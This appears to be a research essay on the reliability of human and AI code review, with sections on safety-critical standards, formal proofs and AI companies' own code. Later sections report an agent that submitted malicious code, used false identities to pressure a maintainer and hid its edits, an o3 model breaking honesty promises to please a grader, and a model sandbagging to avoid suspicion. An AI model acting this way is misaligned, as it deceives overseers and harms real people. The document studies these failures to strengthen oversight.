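Forced engagement reduced overreliance, though people still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Judging from the averages, people forced to engage were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% for those who saw its explanation immediately, which would cancel most of the gain from reduced overreliance. Forced engagement is therefore most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as with a serious security flaw.

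People may put up with the burden for only a limited time. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that people often found the most effective designs frustrating, complex or cumbersome. In the meal experiment, people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests asking reviewers to name the failure they expect before they see the test results, or to give a reason based on evidence before they accept a high-risk change. Before opening the agent's summary, a reviewer of the discount fix might have to write down how a customer could still get the discount twice. A reviewer who thought of simultaneous requests would then know to check how the code handles them. But the text warns that experienced reviewers may learn to enter meaningless words to get past the question, and that the extra step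 could backfire if deadlines stay the same.

The evidence from programming is less direct. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) describes a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried one tool that showed an AI's review at the start and another that helped only when asked. They mostly preferred the first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Their preference doesn't show which tool helped them catch more bugs, and the tool they preferred gave them less chance to form their own view.

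### When the AI's review comes first

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) measured what problems developers found after reading an AI's review. The researchers planted problems in small Java and Python programs, from duplicated code to errors in logic. Then 29 developers, with an average of 11 years' programming experience, carried out 72 reviews of the programs.

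Participants reviewed some programs without help, some with a review written by GPT-4, and some with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written the last kind of review themselves but told participants it was automatically generated.

| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
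| Review time (average) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| Confidence (out of 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

With GPT-4's review, developers reported more problems but found no more of the planted ones. The additional problems were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated GPT-4's extra findings 1.6 out of 3 for severity on average, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems. In one program, GPT-4 missed that a function meant to produce hexadecimal numbers used base 8 instead of base 16.

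Participants kept 89% of GPT-4's findings on average and mostly commented on the lines it had pointed to. GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. If a developer working separately from GPT-4 had found 50%, and the two had missed problems independently, together they would have found about 71%. Developers who started from GPT-4's review actually found 50%, which suggests that they searched less themselves. However, 71% is probably too high a target, because some problems are hard for both people and AI.

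The study is too small to rule out that GPT-4's review halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted problem, and the differences in time were not significant. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the complete review gives some idea of how people might use a much better AI reviewer. Participants who received it found nearly all the planted problems because it pointed them out, but they saved no time because they still had to read and check each comment.

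Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers finish their own review before they see the AI's. This forced engagement should preserve the benefit of two separate searches, but it would also rule out saving time. The experiment didn't test this order.

### Where current review agents miss bugs

AI reviewers have improved greatly since GPT-4. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presented CRBugBench, a test built from 1,000 pull requests in 98 open-source projects. Each pull request had introduced a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were found afterwards. An agent succeeded if one of its top five comments identified the bug.

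The best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs. Each review cost $2.97 on average and took about 10 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had let through.

Agents did worse on large changes, changes that mixed several kinds of file, and bug fixes. The odds of finding a bug were 2.6 times as high when it was visible in the diff as when the agent had to consult other files, know the project or run the code. Performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on another 800 changes from one company's private code. Only 23% of the bugs in that code were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the drop.

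Agents opened the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs and commented on that file in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. This resembles the "looking but not seeing" that researchers have observed in people. Agents spent most of their steps reading and searching, and only 8% running code.

Descriptions and comments sometimes misled the AI reviewers. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because the code comment and the pull request description both stated what the code was meant to do. An AI reviewer may therefore fail for the same reason as a person who has read a reassuring summary. The discount fix presents two of these difficulties because it is a bug fix and its confident description is false.

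Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the best agent would together catch 82.1% of the bugs. This figure follows largely from how they built the test. They credit people with the half of the bugs that were caught before the merge and none of the others, then add the 64.2% of the other half that the agent found. The figure also depends on people searching just as hard when they have an AI reviewer, which the experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives reason to doubt.

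The benchmark doesn't measure false alarms. Claude Opus 5 made about six comments per review, and a reviewer would have to check them all to learn which were right.

### AI reviewers in daily work

AI reviewers have not clearly saved companies time. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) studied a review bot in industry and found that pull requests took longer to close overall once teams had the bot, perhaps because developers were fixing the problems it flagged. Most developers still thought such tools improved the code, though some worried that the bot missed critical issues.

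For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and collected 2,590 survey responses there in July and August 2026. Developers who used AI for review did not report less difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes. When review bots made too many unhelpful comments, people ignored them or scaled them back.

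The survey also found that 71% of developers had shifted their own reviewing towards larger questions such as design and intent. Some interviewees were less concerned about doing so because they trusted AI review to clear up defects. That trust is sensible only if the AI catches enough of the defects in their particular code. Suppose again that 20 out of 100 changes contain a defect, and that human review is worth the time only when the chance of a defect is above 10%. An AI reviewer that caught 70% of the defects would leave 6, too few to justify further human review. If it caught only 45%, it would leave 11, and human review would still be worthwhile. A team that relied on results from open-source projects could therefore stop checking too soon if the AI caught fewer defects in the team's code.

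Developers in the study also worried about relying too much on AI review. For review problems in general, they favoured more organisational support and more work by authors before they submit a change, such as running an AI review and fixing what it finds. The human reviewer would then receive a cleaner change without a list of AI comments to steer their attention. But fixing the obvious mistakes would also remove some of the signs that make reviewers suspicious, and the remaining defects would be ones the AI had missed.

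## Human oversight of safety-critical software and of AI companies' own code

A defect in safety-critical software, such as the code that runs an aircraft's flight controls or an infusion pump, can kill someone. AI companies have a further concern because they use coding agents on the programs that train and test later models. In both settings, several people and tools normally check a change before anyone relies on it. A misleading summary of the change does the most harm when it gets past more than one of these checks.

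### How many defects escape

Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes, and 50 of them contain one serious defect each. A reviewer who reads every change finds 60% of the defects, so 20 escape. If reassuring summaries lead the reviewer to approve a third of the changes unread, and defects are as common in those as in the rest, 30 escape.

A second reviewer who also finds 60% of defects, and whose misses are unrelated to the first reviewer's, would catch 12 of the 20 defects the first reviewer missed, leaving 8. But if the same summary misleads both reviewers in the same way, the second finds nothing new and all 20 remain undetected.

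| Who reviews the changes | Defects found | Defects that escape |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, every change | 30 | 20 |
| One reviewer, skipping a third | 20 | 30 |
| Two reviewers, every change, unrelated misses | 42 | 8 |
| Two reviewers, every change, identical misses | 30 | 20 |
| Two reviewers, each skipping a third at random | 32 | 18 |
| Two reviewers, both skipping the same third | 28 | 22 |

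In the last row, two reviewers let through more defects than one reviewer who checks everything. About 17 of the 50 defects are in changes that nobody reads, and the two reviewers miss about 5 of the other 33. Adding a reviewer doesn't make up for the skipped reviews if both reviewers skip the same changes.

These numbers are invented. None of the experiments on tone or confidence measured how many code reviews people skip, so the real share could be far below a third. Reviewers may also be good at choosing what to skip. If the skipped changes contained only 5 of the 50 defects, skipping them would raise the number of missed defects from 20 to 23.

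Later testing reduces the harm but may not change the relative difference between full and partial review. If tests caught 70% of the defects a reviewer missed, 6 would remain after full review and 9 after partial review, which is still 50% more. Tests may also do worse than usual on these defects, since a reassuring summary is most convincing when no test shows it to be wrong.

### What safety standards require

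DO-178C (2011), the main standard for civil aircraft software, sorts software by the harm a failure could cause, from Level A (catastrophic) to Level E (no effect on safety), and sets more objectives for the more severe levels. Developers meet these objectives through reviews, analyses and tests, and must keep evidence of the work. A reviewer would find it hard to skip many reviews without leaving a gap in the records, although a completed checklist doesn't show how closely anyone read the code.

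At Level A, 30 of the 71 objectives require independence, which mainly means that someone other than the developer does the checking. A tool can do this checking, but if nobody verifies its output, the team must first show that the tool is reliable enough, through a process called qualification. A team could therefore let an assistant write Level A code if the team fully verified the result, but it couldn't replace a required review with an unqualified AI reviewer.

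Independence in this sense concerns who does the checking, so two people could satisfy the requirement even if both had first read an agent's claim that a problem was "completely fixed". They might then tend to miss the same problems. A team could reduce this risk by giving one of them only the requirements and the code.

Level A also requires a demanding standard of test coverage called modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. In the discount fix, the main condition is whether the order already carries the code. Testing one order with the code and one without it would cover that condition, but neither test would reveal what happens when two requests arrive at once. DO-178C also requires tests based on the software's requirements, which could expose the flaw if someone had written a requirement about simultaneous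 requests.

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for cars, grades risks from A to D, with D the most serious. Its 2018 edition highly recommends formal inspection of software units for grades B to D. For the most critical safety reviews, it calls for a reviewer who is independent of the team in management, resources and authority to release the product.

Under the car standard, manufacturers also assess how likely a development tool is to introduce an error or fail to detect one, and how likely the team is to notice. The more confident they are that the team would notice, the less they need to qualify the tool. A manufacturer that relies on human review for this confidence needs a realistic estimate of the share of errors reviewers catch. In the example above, the reviewer catches 60% if they read every change but 40% if summaries lead them to skip a third, and the manufacturer could not detect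 the drop from the code alone.

IEC 62304, the standard for medical device software, has three safety classes. The highest is for software that could contribute to death or serious injury. For that class, manufacturers must check each unit of code against criteria that include, where relevant, the order of events, fault handling and boundary conditions. A similar list could help with the discount fix. A reviewer who had to consider the order of events might think of simultaneous requests, however confident the summary was. IEC 62304 does not set graded levels of reviewer independence, as the standards for aircraft and cars do.

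### Automation bias in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on a system's output.

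The article governs high-risk AI systems, which could include a hospital's AI system for reading scans. An infusion pump's ordinary control program would not become a high-risk AI system just because a coding agent wrote it. Even where the article applies, it concerns the people who oversee the system in use, such as radiologists, rather than the developers who review its code. The Act also leaves cars and aircraft largely to their own sectors' rules.

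Article 14 does not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into certain regulated products.

Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. The medical students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues knew the alerts were sometimes wrong, but many still followed them. A provider could do more by making the system's output easier to check, which would fit the article's broader requirement for effective oversight.

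### What machine-checked proofs take over

A confident summary can mislead a person but not a proof checker, a small program that verifies each logical step of a proof. A machine-checked proof shows that a program has some stated property for every input the statement covers. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense in a proof, because the checker will reject it and the AI will have to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

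Formal proofs about software used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

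The project began with existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs to see whether any makes it fail. Passing these tests doesn't rule out a crash on an untested input. Anthropic restated the tests' expected outcomes as properties of the compiled programs, Claude wrote the proofs, and a checker called Rocq verified them. EconoTimes reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. Claude also patched bugs it found along the way.

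The proofs assume that the program does one thing at a time and has a fixed amount of memory, and they rely on mathematical models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Within those limits, reviewers no longer have to search for an input that crashes the program. The proofs don't rule out other bugs in the libraries.

A proof of this kind wouldn't catch the flaw in the discount fix, because giving a customer the same discount twice isn't a crash. A proof about a program that does one thing at a time also doesn't cover two requests that arrive together.

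### Judging the specification

A proof is only as useful as the statement it proves, which programmers call the specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain in *The proof is in the spec* that a checker can't determine whether the formal model matches the real code or whether the specification matches what people want. Their employer, Runtime Verification, sells expertise in this kind of work, but their examples illustrate the problem well.

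In one test, researchers asked Claude for a formal model of Etcd, a program that uses a published method called Raft to keep copies of data consistent across several computers. Claude essentially reproduced the model from the original Raft paper, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's own code. In the same set of tests, leading models wrote specifications with nearly perfect syntax, but only about 46% matched the code's behaviour.

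A specification can also be true and useless. In another example from Tolmach and Klaus, an AI had to translate a deliberately false algebraic claim into formal language: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct answer is 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies 5 by 9. The AI specified that x was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Because any conclusion follows logically from an impossible premise, the false claim became provable. A reader who saw only that the checker had accepted the proof would have no reason to suspect a problem.

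Anthropic's method leaves less room for both kinds of error. The properties came from existing tests, so Claude had less freedom to choose ones that were easy to prove. The proofs are also about the compiled programs rather than an AI's paraphrase of the code. They still depend on the models of Linux and the processor, which somebody has to check.

To prove the discount fix correct, someone would have to specify that no order receives the same discount twice, however many requests arrive and in whatever sequence. Someone would then have to confirm that the formal version of this requirement means the same thing. Programmers may be poor at this, since those in the assertion experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues recognised only about half of the wrong assertions. AI reviewers are not a complete answer either, since AI judges missed a quarter of the failures in AI-written specifications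 in research that Tolmach and Klaus cite.

Proofs therefore move part of the reviewer's job from the code to the specification, where a misleading comment could still do harm. This can still be worthwhile, because one sentence about discounts is much shorter than the code that implements it and should rarely change, so a company could reasonably have several people examine it separately.

### Agents that review their own code

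Most companies have no standard for AI-written code as strict as those in aviation. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
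|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all AI-generated code | 82% |
| Very confident of understanding AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones | 26% |
| Reviewers do not consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny | 68% |
| The organisation relies on agents to review code that those agents wrote | 47% |
| The organisation has clear review standards and applies them consistently | 14% |
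| The organisation tracks defects that reach users | 22% |

Respondents commonly report reviewing the code, but their review is often shallow. When asked how well they understand it, 58% said they grasp the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Someone who grasps only the intent of the discount fix would probably approve it, because the intent is sound.

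An agent that reviews its own code may repeat the same misunderstanding. If it never considered simultaneous requests while writing the fix, it may not consider them during review either. This would bring the team closer to the table's row for identical misses. Using a fresh session, a different model or an instruction to look for a particular failure might make the misses less alike. The survey didn't measure how many defects such reviews find.

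Seventy-four percent of respondents said that a person usually checks the AI reviewer's findings. This protects a team from false alarms, but not from defects the AI didn't mention. To find those, the person would also have to search the code separately, and developers in the experiment by Tufano and colleagues seemed to do less of that once they had an AI's review.

Few of the organisations could tell whether a change in their assistant's style had made review worse. A team that let 30 serious defects through instead of 20 would have to count them to notice, and only about a fifth of respondents said their organisations do so. Responsibility is also unclear. If one agent writes a change, another reviews it and an automated system merges it, 48% of respondents would hold the person who requested the change accountable, while 14% would choose the person who approved it.

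The sponsor benefits if people believe human review can't keep up, and the respondents may not be typical of the industry. The survey is better evidence that these practices are common than of exactly how common they are.

### How AI companies check their own code

AI companies were early and heavy users of their own coding tools. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025) surveyed 132 of the company's engineers and researchers in August 2025. They reported using Claude in about 60% of their work, but most said they could fully delegate no more than a fifth of it. At Microsoft, nearly all the engineers in Butler and colleagues' experiment used AI to generate code at least occasionally. These figures measure how often people use AI, not what share of the code it writes, and they predate the current generation of agents.

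CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company records the defects each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a human reviews their work until their record improves.

A rule like this can direct attention to the changes that need it, as long as style doesn't influence the choice. An agent's description of a change as a "small, safe fix" would be a poor basis for judging its risk. Gill recommends sorting changes by how they could fail and how much damage that could do, regardless of who wrote them, and sending changes to payment logic to an engineer who owns that area. Under that rule, the discount fix would get human review even if its summary made it sound trivial.

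AI companies also use AI to look for defects in ways that don't depend on anyone's impression of the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 translate one of the company's software kits into formal models. A couple of short prompts produced 16 pull requests that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two events happens first. The flaw in the discount fix is also a race condition. These fixes don't show that the remaining code is correct, but each came with a specific claim that a reviewer could check.

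Mistakes in some of the code inside AI companies can be harder to notice than mistakes in the online shop's code, where customers who are charged the wrong amount will complain. For example, an agent might edit the program that scores a new model's safety tests and accidentally make it leave out runs that ended in an error. If the model behaved badly in many of those runs, its score will improve. The agent's summary may call the change a success, and the people who read the results may be pleased with them, so a reviewer may be the only person with a reason to look for the mistake.

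An assistant might also introduce such a defect deliberately. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, looked for this in four leading models working as coding assistants inside a simulated AI company. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) reports no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Newer models have since replaced these, so the result offers limited reassurance about current ones.

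### A model that pressured a maintainer

UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. In July 2026, one agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created false identities and used them to press the maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

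The institute had run the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took actions outside the test's scope that targeted real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did this in nine of 43 runs. Most of these actions were less serious than the attempt to pressure the maintainer.

The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block misuse. In some runs, mistakes in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve by permitted means. Because these conditions were unusual, the incident doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would behave this way.

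It does show why reviewers need to know whether opinions are independent. Several accounts that support a change can look like several people who have examined it, but if one agent controls them all, they add no more evidence than a single account. In the example of 1,000 changes, a team that mistook such support for a second review would expect 8 defects to escape when 20 actually would.

UK AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage, but adds that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people's vigilance. A project could rely less on vigilance by requiring approval from people whose identities it has confirmed and by running unfamiliar code only in isolation, since neither measure depends on how convincing the author sounds.

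The institute then investigated why the model had acted this way. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) presents the findings, and *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the technical account. The team recreated the test in a simulation and studied the model's reasoning. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

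Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor. A monitor who reads "these accounts belong to the test" may accept the explanation without checking it, much as a code reviewer may accept an assistant's claim that something is "completely fixed". Both need evidence beyond what the agent says.

The incident involved deliberate deception, so it isn't evidence about the effect of friendly or confident wording in everyday summaries. The maintainer resisted the pressure, so social influence doesn't always work on reviewers.

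### Whether training on approval could reward persuasive style

Training could produce persuasive summaries without any plan to deceive. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's many responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another AI model, or a system based on people's ratings. If people rate reassuring summaries more highly, training on those ratings could make summaries more reassuring, whether or not the code improves.

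*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), provides some evidence on whether models learn to pursue the grader's approval itself. This is hard to test because a model that seeks approval behaves identically to one that seeks to help users whenever the grader rewards helpful work. The researchers therefore taught models that pleasing the grader conflicted with helping users.

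They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and company memos, and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy learned, for example, that the grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that users preferred single ones. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then did the same programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often each used double quotation marks:

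**gap = rate when the grader prefers them and users don't − rate when users prefer them and the grader doesn't**

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. If the first copy used double quotation marks in 70% of programs and the second in 30%, the gap would be 40 percentage points. The main results use log-odds instead, because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

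The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions favored the grader more strongly than earlier ones. When the conflict was between two other parties, the results changed comparatively little from version to version.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its coding task only by lying. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

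| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards completing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents attributed the opposite preference to OpenAI's leadership. The later version depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted, with a gap of 78 points, compared with 16 for the earlier one.

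The study doesn't test whether this applies to human reviewers. Its graders were automated, and it measured coding style and promise-keeping rather than persuasive summaries. The fictional documents described the style users preferred as the one developers merge more often, yet the later versions still tended to follow the automated grader. This suggests that human approval would shape a model's behaviour mainly if it determined the model's reward.

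Suppose training gave a model one point for each approval. In the opening example, a reviewer who reads every change approves 20 of the 50 defective ones, and a reviewer who skips a third of the changes approves 30. Reassuring summaries that led the reviewer to skip that third would earn the model 10 more points per 1,000 changes, even though the code was no better. The model wouldn't need to know anything about reviewers, since training would strengthen whatever wording tended to come before an approval.

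A model that reasons about its graders could also adapt a summary to what it expects a reviewer to check. Højmark and colleagues cite a related case from outside code review, in which Anthropic reported that a Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

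The weakest assumption in this argument is that an assistant's style affects whether reviewers approve its code. The experiments on tone and confidence partly support this, but none measured how often professional reviewers merge defective code because of a summary. Companies can also base rewards on other evidence, such as hidden tests or whether a change later needed repair. The version of o3 that most often broke its promise did so only 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Rewarding accurate summaries might therefore work, at least where the model expects someone to check them.

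A company could test whether its training rewards persuasion by training two copies of a coding model, one on reviewers' approvals and the other on outcomes confirmed months later. It could then give both copies tasks that they often get wrong. If the copy trained on approvals described defective code as "completely fixed" more often than the other copy did, that would be direct evidence that training on approvals rewards persuasion.
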